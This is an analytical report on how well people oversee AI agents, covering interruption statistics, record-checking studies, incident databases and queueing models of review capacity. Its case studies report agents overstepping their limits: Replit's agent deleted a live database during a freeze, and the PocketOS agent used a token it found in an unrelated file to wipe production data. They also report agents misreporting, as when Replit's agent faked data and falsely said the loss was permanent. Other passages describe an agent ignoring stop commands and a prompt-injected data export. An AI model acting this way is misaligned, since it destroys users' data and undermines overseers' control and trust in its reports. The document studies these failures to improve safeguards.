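A second trend in the February study seems to contradict the first. Users with about ten sessions interrupted Claude Code in 5% of turns, where a turn is the work the agent does between starting and stopping. More experienced users interrupted it in about 9% of turns. Anthropic argues that experienced users still oversee the agent, but have moved from approving each action to watching the work and stepping in when something goes wrong.

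This is plausible, because someone who approves every action has little reason to interrupt, and someone who no longer has to answer dozens of harmless prompts can watch the agent more closely. The poor results from the planted command also fit Anthropic's view that good oversight means being able to intervene when it matters rather than approving every action.

But the interruption rate could rise for several other reasons. Users who have turned the prompts off can no longer correct the agent by refusing one, so some of the extra interruptions may replace those refusals. Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input. They may also let the agent work longer in each turn, which gives them more time to interrupt. If their turns were twice as long, a rise from 5% to 9% would mean slightly fewer interruptions per minute.

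Turn length is close to the measure of delegation, in minutes, needed to test for a threshold. The median turn stayed at around 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026, then fell somewhat. The rise was smooth across releases of new models, so people did not suddenly delegate much more each time a better model arrived. But the study didn't measure how many errors users caught in turns of different lengths.

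Many interruptions also have little to do with errors. In a sample of 500,000, the largest group (32%) supplied missing technical context or corrections. Another 17% came from users who found the agent slow, stuck or excessive, 7% from users who had enough help to continue on their own, and 5% from users who had changed their minds. The published rates don't separate sessions with auto-approve from sessions without it, so it isn't clear that the people who turned off approval prompts were the ones who interrupted more.

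The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* (2026) describes the rise in interruptions as slight, and experienced users still let about 91% of turns run without stepping in. That could reflect excellent judgement or neglect, and the interruption rate alone doesn't show which. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 of every 1,000 turns contain an error. New users interrupt 50 turns, 40 of them because of an error, so they catch 40% of the errors. Experienced users interrupt 90 turns. If 80 of those interruptions concern errors, they catch 80%, but if only 30 do, they catch 30%. Distinguishing these cases would require a count of the errors that users let pass, which the February study doesn't have.

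People may also intervene less as an agent's work improves. Among Anthropic's staff, the average number of interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. The agent probably needed less correcting. If so, a rise or fall in the intervention rate doesn't by itself show whether oversight is strong or weak.

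Careful watching may leave almost no trace in a log. Dissanayake and colleagues recorded their participants' typing, cursor movements, gaze and heart rate. When participants resolved a silent defect, they spent 62% of the time without typing, compared with 43% when they missed it, presumably because they were reading and thinking. Cursor movements and the heart and breathing measures did not distinguish the two outcomes, and gaze did not do so reliably. But the interviewee who scrolled through YouTube while an agent worked could also have produced a log without keystrokes.

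*Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) offers more direct evidence that watching can help. Participants supervised agents on websites containing dark patterns, designs that manipulate people into choices they wouldn't otherwise make. In 14 of 16 tasks, people were less likely to fall for the manipulation when they were supervising an agent. They often avoided it by stopping the task when the agent did something unexpected, such as failing to scroll through the terms and conditions, which kept them safe but left the task unfinished. Eight participants described switching between the agent's written plan and its live screen, and they often missed actions because the screen changed too quickly.

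An agent can also stop by itself to ask the user a question. Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, which gives users a reason to check its work on hard tasks. But an agent won't ask if it is wrong without being unsure, and most silent defects arise this way.

In other products built on Anthropic's models, people seem to be less involved when tasks are complex. Anthropic estimated that 87% of agents' actions on the simplest tasks had some human involvement, compared with 67% on highly complex ones. Both figures are upper limits, because the AI model that classified the actions sometimes recorded human involvement where there was none. The gap suggests that people check agents' work less often on tasks where errors are probably harder to see.

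### Checking the record afterwards

If nobody watched the agent work, the user has to rely on its record of what it did. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of this, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. The agent browsed the web and left a list of its steps, with summaries and screenshots.

In the opening study, participants ran several tasks at once and then decided whether they were satisfied. One task asked how much a family would save by buying annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of the 12 answers were wrong. In six cases, the agent couldn't find the price for a child and used an estimate. Three participants noticed, but none worked out the correct answer. In another task, the record listed three items added to a food order, but only two had been added to the basket. The participant read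 the record and believed it, so reading it more closely would not have helped.

The researchers then tested three ways of summarising the record. Each participant judged finished answers, some right and some wrong. Participants recognised 39% of the wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% with a short text linked to evidence, and 65% with a checklist of requirements and assumptions. The tasks differed between the displays, so the ranking is uncertain. When participants accepted a wrong answer, they often wrote that the agent's process looked reasonable, but a reasonable process can still contain an error, such as a wrong price.

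For the final study, the researchers built a new display around the checklist and compared it with the ordinary record. Participants who correctly identified a wrong answer took an average of 230 seconds with the new display and 271 with the ordinary record. Overall accuracy was 77% with the new display and 73% with the ordinary record. The published averages imply that participants caught 13 of 24 wrong answers with each, and that the small difference in accuracy came from two correct answers they rejected when using the ordinary record. When participants accepted a wrong answer, their average confidence was 4.8 out of 7 with the new display and 3.6 with the ordinary record. With only 12 participants, this is weak evidence, but it suggests that a better display can help people check faster and make them more certain without helping them catch more wrong answers.

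These participants caught 54% of wrong answers, while Anthropic's testers refused 13.6% of dangerous commands. The difference doesn't show that a record is easier to check than a prompt, because Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues told their participants to look for errors and gave them about five minutes for each answer. Several participants said they wouldn't make that much effort in everyday life.

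### Putting it right

Someone who finds an error after the agent has acted still has to repair it. *Do It For Me vs. Do It With Me* (Khurana, Su and colleagues, 2025) compared two assistants for the spreadsheet program Google Sheets and the design program Figma. One tried to do the whole task. The other automated only the trivial steps, when the user asked, and explained the rest with pictures. All 20 participants used both.

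No participant finished a task with the fully automatic assistant, and six gave up on it. With the guided assistant, 11 participants finished the spreadsheet task and six finished the design task. Participants made 89 trial-and-error attempts with the guided assistant and 192 with the automatic one. About three quarters of those 192 involved undoing something the assistant had done wrong.

The researchers built the automatic assistant to fail at times, as they believed real ones did, so the completion rates can't show that full automation is worse in general. But the experiment does isolate the last part of the catch rate. The mistakes were often obvious (the assistant coloured a whole spreadsheet when it should have coloured only values above 40). Participants could undo them, but many still couldn't get the right result. Guided users took most of the steps themselves, and about half of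 them said the instructions helped them check the automation and make fewer errors. The chance that a person can still act may therefore fall well before an agent does anything irreversible.

Irreversible actions seem to be rare. In its February study, Anthropic estimated that 0.8% of nearly a million actions by agents were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. An AI model classified the actions, and it couldn't always tell real ones from tests.

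A small share per action can still add up over a long run. If each action independently had a 0.8% chance of being irreversible, the chance that a run of n actions included at least one would be:

P(at least one) = 1 − 0.992ⁿ

That gives about 8% for ten actions, 33% for 50, 55% for 100 and 91% for 300. The curve is smooth, although an irreversible step can cause a jump within a single run. Real irreversible actions are less evenly spread. An agent that writes to customers may take them all day, while one that edits code on a separate branch may never take one. If the user can tell in advance which step is irreversible, a single prompt just before it would protect them at that step as well as a hundred prompts would, and they would be less tired when they read it.

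## What do incident reports show about agents that act before anyone checks?

None of the dangerous commands in Anthropic's experiment ran. Public incident reports are the main evidence of what happens when such commands do run. They show fairly clearly how people lose the chance to correct an agent, but they can't show how often this happens.

### 695 incidents

Wang and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University drew their incidents from the AI Incident Database and the AIAAIC Repository, which collect publicly reported cases of AI systems causing harm or controversy. Together the two held 3,754 records on 17 June 2026. The researchers searched them for 98 agent products by name, for records tagged "agentic", and for titles containing "agent" or "bot". After removing duplicates, they checked 950 candidates against the linked news reports. They dropped 255 because the system wasn't an agent,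 it hadn't caused any actual failure or harm, or the failure didn't arise between the agent and the people using or encountering it.

They also checked 280 of the records their search had passed over and found 23 that belonged in the study, all of which fit the existing categories. At that rate, the search missed about 230 incidents in all, so the 695 are perhaps three quarters of the relevant incidents in the two repositories.

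The researchers coded each incident as low or high autonomy. In the 453 low-autonomy incidents, the user took part in each contribution the AI made. In the 242 high-autonomy incidents, the AI took the lead, and the user only delegated the task, approved proposals or observed the results. These levels only loosely match suggestion, drafting and execution. Low autonomy includes both a consultant's AI-written report and an Alexa speaker that recorded a private conversation and sent it to one of the owner's contacts.

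The list of 12 kinds of failure comes from the incidents themselves, and one incident can involve several kinds. Two researchers separately coded 139 incidents and agreed well. Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance, was 0.74 to 0.93 for the kinds of failure and 0.95 for autonomy.

| Kind of failure | Low autonomy | High autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| People don't know they are dealing with an AI, or in what role | 63 | 25 |
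| People can't tell where information came from | 184 | 40 |
| Users can't see what the agent is doing | 19 | 19 |
| Users can't easily pause, redirect or limit it | 45 | 36 |
| The agent does more than the user asked | 170 | 91 |
| **Undetected failure** | 114 | 38 |
| **No timely intervention** | 6 | 54 |
| **Failed intervention** | 25 | 17 |
| **No effective repair** | 22 | 20 |
| Behaviour drifts over time | 43 | 13 |
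| Old permissions extend to new activities | 16 | 28 |
| Users become dependent on the agent | 49 | 5 |

All 12 kinds occurred at both low and high autonomy, but they took different forms. For example, a student asked an image tool to make her headshot look more professional, and it lightened her skin and gave her blue eyes. A journalist asked OpenAI's Operator to find cheap eggs, and it bought a dozen for about $31. Both systems did more than the user asked, but the student could discard the picture, while the journalist had already paid. The researchers acknowledge that the overlap comes partly from their method, because they developed the categories from a set of mostly low-autonomy incidents.

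### Four ways to fail once something is wrong

The four kinds in bold concern what happens after an error has occurred. In an undetected failure, nobody notices the error before it affects later steps or other people. At low autonomy, the error was usually in finished work that looked normal. The consultancy Deloitte gave an Australian government department a A$440,000 report containing invented references and a made-up quotation from a court judgment. An academic outside the firm found them after publication. At high autonomy, the error could spread through further steps. An agent from the app-building company Lovable wrote an access check backwards, so it blocked authorized users and admitted unauthorized ones, much the same mistake as the reversed comparison in the online shop's clean-up job. More than 170 applications went live with the error, and one of them exposed 18,697 user records.

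In incidents with no timely intervention, the failure is visible, but nobody has a real chance to stop it before it takes effect. Apple's AI summaries notified users that a darts player had won a championship whose final had not yet been played, and those users were the first people to see the mistake. In a high-autonomy case, someone tricked a financial firm's agent into exporting 45,000 customer records with a request that looked like routine administration. The firm required no approval before the export, and its log recorded the export only after the data had left.

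An intervention fails when it doesn't restore control. Summer Yue, who works on AI safety at Meta, watched an agent called OpenClaw start deleting the emails in her inbox. She repeatedly told it from her phone to stop, but it kept going until she reached her computer and shut down the process. By then it had deleted more than 200 emails.

In some incidents, people couldn't undo or correct the result afterwards. Microsoft Copilot falsely described a German journalist as the perpetrator of crimes he had reported on. The company removed the claim, but it came back after three days. Another agent, exploring a gym's booking system, took a member who had never used the agent off a waiting list and then couldn't restore the place.

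In an undetected failure, either nobody looked or someone looked and didn't see the problem. The other three are failures to act. They distinguish whether there is enough time, whether the stop control works, and whether anyone can reverse the result. A single probability of being able to act combines all three questions.

At low autonomy, coders recorded 114 undetected failures and 53 failures of the other three kinds. At high autonomy, they recorded 38 and 91. This fits the idea that people using more autonomous agents are limited more often by what they can still do than by what they notice. But 54 of the 91 are cases of no timely intervention, and the definitions partly explain why these are concentrated at high autonomy. At low autonomy, the user takes part in every contribution, so there is nearly always a chance to object. Wang and colleagues draw no conclusions from differences in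 the counts.

### Why the counts don't give a catch rate

Calculating a catch rate requires knowing how many errors people caught and how many they missed, but incident repositories contain very few caught errors. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two companies each appear in a repository ten times. Staff at one company stopped another 990 errors that nobody reported, and staff at the other stopped ten. Their catch rates are 99% and 50%, but their records look the same. The study may also have screened out some near misses, because it removed 52 candidates in which the agent had caused no actual failure or harm.

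The repositories also miss many failures. Wang and colleagues compared 20 AIAAIC incidents and 16 from the AI Incident Database whose titles contained "agent", and only six appeared in both. Together, the repositories had recorded 30 distinct incidents. If they had drawn independently from the same pool, the overlap would imply a total of about 53 (20 × 16 ÷ 6). The true number is likely to be higher because the repositories probably rely on much of the same news coverage. The estimate also covers only incidents that somebody made public. The record probably overrepresents severe outcomes, consumer products and stories in English.

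A change in reporting could also look like a change in oversight. The incidents span 2016 to 2026, and most of the high-autonomy ones are from the later years, so comparing the two autonomy levels partly compares old systems with new ones.

Two levels of autonomy are too few to locate a threshold. The high-autonomy group includes both users who approve a plan before the agent starts and users who read a summary after it finishes, and oversight could drop sharply anywhere between the two. The repositories don't record how many actions the agent took between the last human input and the harm, whether there was a checkpoint, or whether anyone could undo the result. Recording these details would help explain failures, but the repositories would still lack the errors that people caught.

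Individual incidents are more useful than the totals. One well-documented case proves that a failure is possible, and its timeline can show when somebody could still have prevented it.

### Replit, July 2025

Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs, was building an application with Replit's coding agent. On 17 July, the eighth day of the project, he posted that the agent had been covering up bugs with fake data and reports, according to TechTarget. The next day, according to Tom's Hardware, he found that the agent had deleted the live database during a freeze on changes.

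Inattention doesn't explain this very well. SaaStr counts eleven warnings in capital letters telling the agent not to make changes, and Lemkin had caught it fabricating data the day before. But SaaStr had not realised that the test and live versions of the application shared a database. When the agent's queries came back empty, it ran destructive commands, and nothing separated them from the company's real data. Lemkin's best chance to act was probably on the eighth day, when he could have made a separate copy of the data or stopped using the agent.

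Lemkin also had a chance to act after the deletion, and nearly missed it. The agent said that the database could not be restored. The Stack notes that Lemkin seemed to believe this, even though Replit's documentation already described a rollback feature that reversed database changes. *An AI-powered coding tool wiped out a software company’s database* (Nolan, 2025) reports that Lemkin later recovered the data manually. The deletion was therefore reversible, but someone who accepted the agent's answer would not have tried to reverse it and would have lost the data.

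OECD's *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025), an entry in a public incident monitor, misleadingly describes the loss as permanent. A researcher using such entries to count irreversible actions would wrongly include this one.

On 20 July, Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, promised to separate development databases from live ones automatically. heise online's *Artificial intelligence* reports that the change was soon in testing and would reach all users without any action on their part. Replit now says in its documentation that the agent's sessions use the development database, so if an agent ignored a freeze today, any data it deleted would by default be test data.

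### PocketOS, April 2026

PocketOS makes software for car rental companies to manage bookings. Its founder, Crane, describes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* how an agent in the coding tool Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the company's live database, which was hosted on Railway. The deletion happened on Friday 24 April, according to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*.

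| When | What happened | What a person could still do |
|---|---|---|
| Friday afternoon | During a routine task in a test environment, the agent's login details don't match | Fix the mismatch, if the agent stops and asks |
| Before the deletion | The agent searches for an access token and finds one in an unrelated file | Notice the search and stop it |
| About nine seconds | One command deletes the volume (the storage unit) holding the live database and its backups | Almost nothing |
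| Within ten minutes | Crane alerts Railway's chief executive publicly | Ask Railway to recover the data |
| Saturday | PocketOS restores a three-month-old backup and rebuilds bookings from payments, calendars and emails | Limit the damage by hand |
| Sunday | Railway restores the recent data | Repair what is left |

It isn't clear whether anyone was watching the agent. ICAEW, an accountancy body, states that Crane was monitoring it and could do nothing. Crane's own post does not mention this, and in an interview for *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (Leib, 2026), Crane asked what happens "when there's not a human in the loop". Even if Crane was watching, nine seconds was too short to intervene.

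A permission prompt might not have helped either. The command identified the volume by a string of letters and numbers, with nothing to show that it held live data. When Crane later asked the agent to explain, it said it had guessed that the deletion would affect only the test environment. Such explanations are weak evidence of why an agent did something, but a person reading the command could easily have made the same guess. The search for a token was probably a better warning, because a routine task in a test environment shouldn't need login details from an unrelated file. Crane doesn't record how long the search lasted.

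Crane had created the token to manage web addresses and did not know that it could also delete data. Crane blames Railway for issuing tokens with unlimited powers. Abdelwahab, giving Railway's side in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, writes that narrower tokens existed, but the process for creating a token didn't make it obvious which to choose. Information Age reports that when critics wrote that PocketOS had given the agent too much access, Crane answered that the agent had found the access by itself. Both sides have a point. The agent could use the token only because somebody had left it where the agent could find it, but Crane had no reason to think it was dangerous.

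The data looked permanently lost for about two days before it was restored. Abdelwahab explains that the deletion had made the customer's own backups look unavailable, but that Railway keeps separate offsite backups for disasters. Once Crane had reached the chief executive, the restoration took about 30 minutes. By then, rental customers had already arrived on the Saturday to collect cars for which the companies had no bookings. Wang and colleagues cite the backups deleted with this database as an example of how an action can destroy the means of reversing it. That was a reasonable reading of the early reports, but other copies had survived.

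### Amazon's Kiro, December 2025

The third case has the least public detail, and accounts of its cause conflict. According to GeekWire, four people told the *Financial Times* that engineers at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud division, had let its coding agent Kiro change a system in mid-December. Kiro chose to "delete and recreate the environment", and a 13-hour interruption followed. A senior employee said the engineers had let the agent work without intervention, and called the result foreseeable.

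Amazon attributes the outage to user error, a misconfigured role (a set of access rights), and says the same thing could have happened with any tool or by hand. It says the outage affected only the service customers use to track their cloud spending, in one of 39 regions, and that no customer contacted the company about it. It calls the newspaper's claim of a second AWS outage false. A spokesperson later told GeekWire that the second event happened elsewhere in Amazon.

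A misconfigured role explains why Kiro was able to delete the environment, but not why it did. The two accounts of the cause are therefore compatible. Amazon's is more useful for preventing a repeat, because a company can restrict an agent's access more reliably than it can predict what the agent will do.

An AWS spokesperson told The Stack that the engineer's role had broader permissions than expected and that Kiro asks for authorisation before every action by default. With that default, a person should have had a chance to look before the deletion. It is unclear from these statements whether the engineer had turned the requests off, so that nobody looked, or had approved this one without seeing the danger.

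The accounts also leave unclear which second check applied. Wang and colleagues write that Kiro inherited the engineer's access and so bypassed the two-person sign-off normally required for production changes. Amazon says only that it made peer review mandatory for production access afterwards. Both could be true if the earlier rule had exceptions. A second reviewer who hadn't given Kiro the task might have asked whether the repair required deleting the environment.

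AWS could rebuild what Kiro had deleted, but it could not undo the hours of downtime for customers. An action's reversibility therefore depends partly on how long it takes to reverse.

### When an action is faster than a person

The PocketOS deletion suggests an argument for a real discontinuity that doesn't depend on tired or careless reviewers. An error becomes visible at some moment, and at some later moment it becomes too late to stop or undo it. Call the time between them the window. A person needs some response time to notice the error, understand it and give an instruction that works. Then:

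P(can still act in time) = P(response time < window)

Suppose five engineers would need 6, 12, 20, 40 and 90 seconds to stop a deletion (these numbers are invented). Four of them would succeed if they had 60 seconds, three if they had 30, one if they had nine, and none if they had five. Training and alertness can shorten response times, but nobody can stop a command before they have had time to read it. Once the window is shorter than the fastest possible response, nobody can correct the error, however closely they pay attention.

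This shows that the chance can fall to zero, but not that it falls suddenly. As the window shrinks from 60 seconds to five, the number of engineers who succeed falls from four to three to one to none. With more engineers, the steps would be smaller. An agent that gradually got faster would therefore produce a steep decline rather than a sudden drop.

Removing a check causes the jump. When an agent has to ask before it deletes anything, the reviewer can take as long as necessary. If the team lets it delete without asking, the time available to stop a deletion drops at once to a few seconds. This is a discontinuity only for that action, and only if a single fast step does all the harm. But OpenClaw deleted Yue's emails over a period of time, so each minute saved in reaching the computer would have saved some of them.

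### Getting the time back

Railway's product is a good test of this argument. When a customer deleted a volume from the website's dashboard, Railway kept it for 48 hours in case they changed their mind. When a program sent the same instruction directly, as the PocketOS agent did, Railway deleted the volume immediately. Another customer had lost a volume this way on 13 April. In the support thread *Postgress volume lost*, a Railway employee explained that the 48-hour window applied only to the dashboard.

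After the PocketOS deletion, Railway extended the 48-hour delay to instructions sent by programs. An agent can still send the command in seconds without anyone looking, but all five engineers in the example would now have time to cancel it. This change removed the jump without making anyone more alert or reducing how much the agent does. The jump therefore came from the software around the agent and was not an inevitable result of delegating more work.

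A delay, such as two days to undo an error, only helps if somebody learns of the error before the delay ends. In *Detached volumes can't be deleted*, meirelon complained that deleted volumes still appeared in the list, and Railway replied that it had emailed a link for restoring them. Such an email makes it much more likely that somebody looks. A missing database is also hard to overlook, and Crane raised the alarm within ten minutes. Silent defects are easier to miss. Nothing in Lovable's process for building and publishing applications revealed the reversed access check, and Deloitte's invented references went uncorrected until after publication.

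Backups make data loss a matter of degree, because a company loses only what changed since the last copy. With hourly copies, that is at most about an hour of data, whereas PocketOS initially faced a gap of three months. Backups help only if the agent can't delete them too, but Railway stored a volume's ordinary backups on the volume itself. Customers may also be without a service while a backup is being restored.

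Some actions can't be undone, such as sending the online shop's customers emails about expired discount codes, as its assistant does. Staged release, which means applying a change to a small part of a system first, can limit the harm. If 10,000 customers hold codes and the assistant emails 100 of them first, a mistake produces 100 wrong emails, and complaints arrive before the other 9,900 go out, as long as the stage gives people enough time to complain. Staged release does little for actions that can't be divided, such as handing a confidential file to a stranger, so those need a check beforehand.

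Limited permissions prevent an action instead of slowing it down. If Crane's token had worked only for web addresses, the agent would have had to ask for help or find another way. Written instructions are not a substitute. The Replit agent had been told in capital letters about a freeze, and Cursor's agent had a rule against running destructive commands unless someone requested them. Wang and colleagues say that an agent weighs a prohibition in its prompt against other requests, so it can still violate the prohibition.

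These remedies are old and well understood, but public descriptions of agents seldom explain how they apply. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (Shi and DiFranzo, 2026) examined 63 papers, manuals and other public documents about agents. Records of what the agent did were clearly visible in 37 of them, the placement of checkpoints in six, and recovery after a wrong action in two. The researchers chose documents with plenty of technical detail, so a typical one may be even less informative. However, companies may have controls they don't describe.

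The three cases also suggest that teams often don't know which of their agents' actions are irreversible. SaaStr didn't know that its test and live databases were the same, Crane didn't know what the token could do, and the AWS engineer's role had more permissions than expected. Conversely, Lemkin and Crane each feared that recoverable data was gone. A team could find out beforehand by giving a person the agent's credentials on a copy of the system and asking them to delete as much as possible, then restore it.

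## What happens when AI produces more work than people can review?

Checkpoints, staged releases and delays before deletion all depend on someone having time to check the work. Agents can produce changes, reports and requests faster than people can read them. A team may therefore run out of time for review even if its reviewers are alert and every action can still be undone.

Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, writes this limit as a simple condition. If V items arrive in a given period, each needs L hours of review, and the reviewers have C hours between them, they can review everything properly only if

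V × L ≤ C

The arithmetic is hard to dispute, but Naito calls the condition an uncalibrated hypothesis about institutions. To apply the condition, an organisation would have to know how long a proper review takes and how many hours of review people can actually do.

### A day with eight hours of reviewing time

Suppose the online shop's reviewers have eight hours a day between them, and a full review of one agent-written change takes 15 minutes. They can review 32 changes. Suppose also that 5% of changes contain an error and that a full review finds 60% of errors. When more than 32 changes arrive, the reviewers check 32 of them at random and the rest go through unread. (All of these numbers are invented.)

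| Changes per day | Expected errors | Changes reviewed | Errors found | Errors missed | Catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.8 | 16 | 0.48 | 0.32 | 60% |
| 32 | 1.6 | 32 | 0.96 | 0.64 | 60% |
| 64 | 3.2 | 32 | 0.96 | 2.24 | 30% |
| 320 | 16 | 32 | 0.96 | 15.04 | 6% |

Up to 32 changes a day, each additional change adds 0.02 missed errors on average, because 5% of changes contain an error and reviewers miss 40% of those. Beyond 32, each adds 0.05, because nobody reads it. The catch rate is 60% up to 32 changes and 58% at 33, so it starts to fall at that threshold but doesn't collapse there. The team might not notice this in its own records, since reviewers still find about one error a day however many more changes arrive.

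The kink depends on the assumption that reviewers always spend 15 minutes on a change. They could instead divide their eight hours equally among all the changes. If they find 60% of the remaining errors in every 15 minutes of review, they would catch 84% of errors with 16 changes a day, 60% with 32, 37% with 64 and 9% with 320, a smooth decline with no kink. Dividing the time equally also catches slightly more errors than leaving some changes unread, because reviewers find the most errors in the first minutes of a review. In practice, they may find almost nothing in a very short review, since they need some time just to work out what a change is for.

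Some evidence indicates that review gets worse when people have less time for each item. Naito cites research on patent examiners, who get fewer hours for each application when they are promoted. After a promotion, examiners searched less and granted more patents, and those patents were less likely to be valid. This research doesn't establish whether review declines gradually or collapses at a threshold.

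### When the work waits in a queue

A team can also make the extra work wait for review. Bartolucci and Vivo (2026) use queueing theory to study this case in *Queue & AI*. Their results come from mathematical derivations and simulations, with no data from real teams.

Work arrives at irregular times, so a queue forms even if the reviewers have enough hours on average. A reviewer who is idle in the morning can't use that hour on changes that arrive in the afternoon. Utilization, written ρ, is the share of available reviewer time that incoming work demands. If items arrive at random and join a single queue, the average wait before review begins is

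wait = ρ/(1 − ρ) × (1 + c²)/2 × average time per item

Here c² measures how much the time per item varies (the variance divided by the square of the mean). The first factor, ρ/(1 − ρ), is 1 at 50% utilization, 4 at 80%, 9 at 90% and 19 at 95%. If a single reviewer takes 15 minutes per item on average and c² is 1, the average wait is 15 minutes at 50% utilization, 1 hour at 80%, 2.25 hours at 90% and 4.75 hours at 95%.

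The curve is smooth but gets very steep. At 100% of capacity there is no stable average, and the backlog eventually grows without limit. Just past this point, though, the backlog builds slowly. A reviewer who gets 101% of the work that fits into a 40-hour week falls behind by only about 24 minutes a week.

A queue delays the discovery of errors but does not by itself let any through. It starts to lower the catch rate if people respond by checking less, and Bartolucci and Vivo show why that can be rational. They assume that the chance of an error remaining after r hours of review is

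p(r) = p∞ + (p₀ − p∞)e^(−κr)

where p₀ is the chance of an error before review, p∞ is the chance that remains however long the review lasts, and κ is the reviewer's skill. Each extra minute therefore helps less than the previous one. Errors that escape come back later as rework, so an AI-assisted task takes r hours plus p(r) times the average repair time.

In one example, a task takes an hour by hand. With AI, the reviewer spends 30 minutes on the draft, but 15% of drafts later come back with an error that takes about 2 hours 20 minutes to repair. The average time per task falls to 51 minutes, but the times vary much more. When one task arrives every two hours on average, the wait rises from 33 minutes without AI to 42 minutes with it. When nine tasks arrive every ten hours, the wait falls from about five hours to about three. AI shortens the wait only if the team would be busy more than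 about 76% of the time without it. Below that level, the occasional long repairs add more to the wait than the lower average time saves.

Now consider a reviewer who glances at a draft and thinks it has a probability π of being wrong. If an error that escapes costs K, the first moments of review reduce the expected loss at a rate of κKπ per hour. But every hour spent on this draft also delays everything behind it, at a cost of θ. Checking the draft is worthwhile only if

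π > θ/(κK)

As the queue gets longer, the threshold θ rises, and more drafts fall below it and get no review. Bartolucci and Vivo compare two workloads that differ only in how common risky drafts are. With the riskier workload, the queue is longer and the threshold rises from about 11% to 33%. By their formula, a draft with a 30% chance of being wrong would get about half an hour of review under the less risky workload and none under the riskier one. The reviewer skips it because the queue is longer, not out of laziness or complacency.

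In this model, the time spent reviewing each draft shrinks gradually to zero as the queue grows. Real reviewers might stop checking more abruptly, because opening a draft and understanding its purpose takes a fixed amount of time that isn't worth spending on a 30-second check.

### When does AI relieve an overloaded team?

A team that already gets more work than it can do by hand needs AI to reduce its total load, including review and repairs. If λ tasks arrive per hour, and each takes τ_H hours of human time by hand and τ_A with AI, the share of tasks that must go to AI is more than

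x_c = (λτ_H − C)/(λ(τ_H − τ_A))

In the same example, a task takes one hour of human time by hand or 0.85 hours with AI, and there is one reviewer (C = 1). If 1.1 tasks arrive per hour, the team must give more than 61% of them to AI to stop the queue from growing. If 1.2 arrive, the queue grows even if AI gets every task, because the work would need 1.02 hours of human time per hour. If review and repairs take longer than doing the job by hand, using AI makes the overload worse, however quickly it drafts.

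This comparison can mislead if customers or another department deal with the errors that get past review, because the team's records will show a saving even though the work has only moved. Bartolucci and Vivo therefore recommend following each task after handover and counting any later repairs.

### Other models and their thresholds

Azevedo (2026), in *Minimal Oversight*, derives a minimum share of outputs that people must review. If an agent is right with probability σ and a reviewer corrects a share c of its errors, the share of outputs that are right in the end is

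σ + (1 − σ) × c × (share reviewed)

In Azevedo's example, the agent is right 55% of the time, reviewers correct 65% of the errors in the outputs they check, and the organisation wants 80% of outputs to be right. Reviewers must then check at least 85% of outputs. Quality changes gradually around that point, from 79.6% when they check 84% of outputs to 80.2% when they check 86%. The threshold exists because the organisation set a target of 80%. A target of 85% would be out of reach, since even full review gives only 84.25%.

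Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, describe a threshold in costs. They assume that computing power and accumulated knowledge keep making tasks cheaper to automate, while human time and experience limit how cheap verification can become. Work that is cheap to automate but too expensive to verify falls into what they call the runaway risk zone, where a company can profit from using the output unchecked. They think verification costs explain why people first adopted AI for chat, images and short pieces of code, which a user can check in seconds.

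The reviewer in Bartolucci and Vivo's model skips a check because other work is waiting, while the company in Catalini and colleagues' model skips it because the company keeps the gains and other people bear much of the harm. Hiring more reviewers would help with the first problem, but the second probably also requires making the company pay for the errors. Different kinds of work would enter the risk zone at different times, so the total share of unverified work could still rise gradually. The argument also depends heavily on verification staying expensive. Catalini and colleagues warn that AI checkers may miss the same errors as the AI they check, but how often that happens would have to be measured.

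| Model | Threshold | Assumption that produces it | What happens just past it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worked example | V × L = C | Full review takes a fixed time | The catch rate starts to fall |
| Bartolucci and Vivo: overload | Utilization of 100% | Work keeps arriving however long the queue is | The backlog grows, slowly at first |
| Bartolucci and Vivo: checking | Risk of θ/(κK) | Reviewers weigh errors against delays | Review time for that draft reaches zero |
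| Azevedo | 85% of outputs reviewed, in the example | A fixed quality target | Quality is slightly below the target |
| Catalini and colleagues | Verification becomes unaffordable | Automation gets cheaper faster than verification | Companies use that kind of work unchecked |

A small increase in work doesn't make the catch rate change suddenly at any of these thresholds. Bartolucci and Vivo's model comes closest to allowing a sudden change. When reviewers check less, more errors return as rework, which lengthens the queue and gives them a reason to check even less. For some settings, the model's equations have several solutions, including an uncongested one with plenty of review and a congested one with little. A team could conceivably move from the first to the second during a busy week and stay there. Bartolucci and Vivo report only the least congested solution and leave open how a team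 would move between solutions, so this is a possibility within the model, not a prediction.

### One person supervising many machines

Robotics researchers have a version of the capacity condition that predates AI agents. *Crowdsourcing Swarm Manipulation Experiments* (2014) describes a study in which Olsen and Wood proposed that the number of robots one person can control is roughly the time a robot can work alone divided by the time it needs from the operator. An operator controlling that many robots is always busy. In their simulated search task, adding robots beyond about eight brought diminishing returns, so performance plateaued rather than collapsed. In the 2014 experiments, performance on some tasks did not plateau.

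Modern robots can need little attention. *Reverse to Advance* (2026) measured how often single robots needed help on four handling tasks and estimated that ten of them would take up 8.5% to 30.8% of one operator's time. At those rates, about 32 robots would fully occupy one person on the most demanding task, and about 118 on the least demanding. These figures are based on averages from one robot at a time, so they don't show how long a robot would wait if several needed help at once. The wait matters little if the robot can safely stop, but it can matter a great deal if something is about to go wrong.

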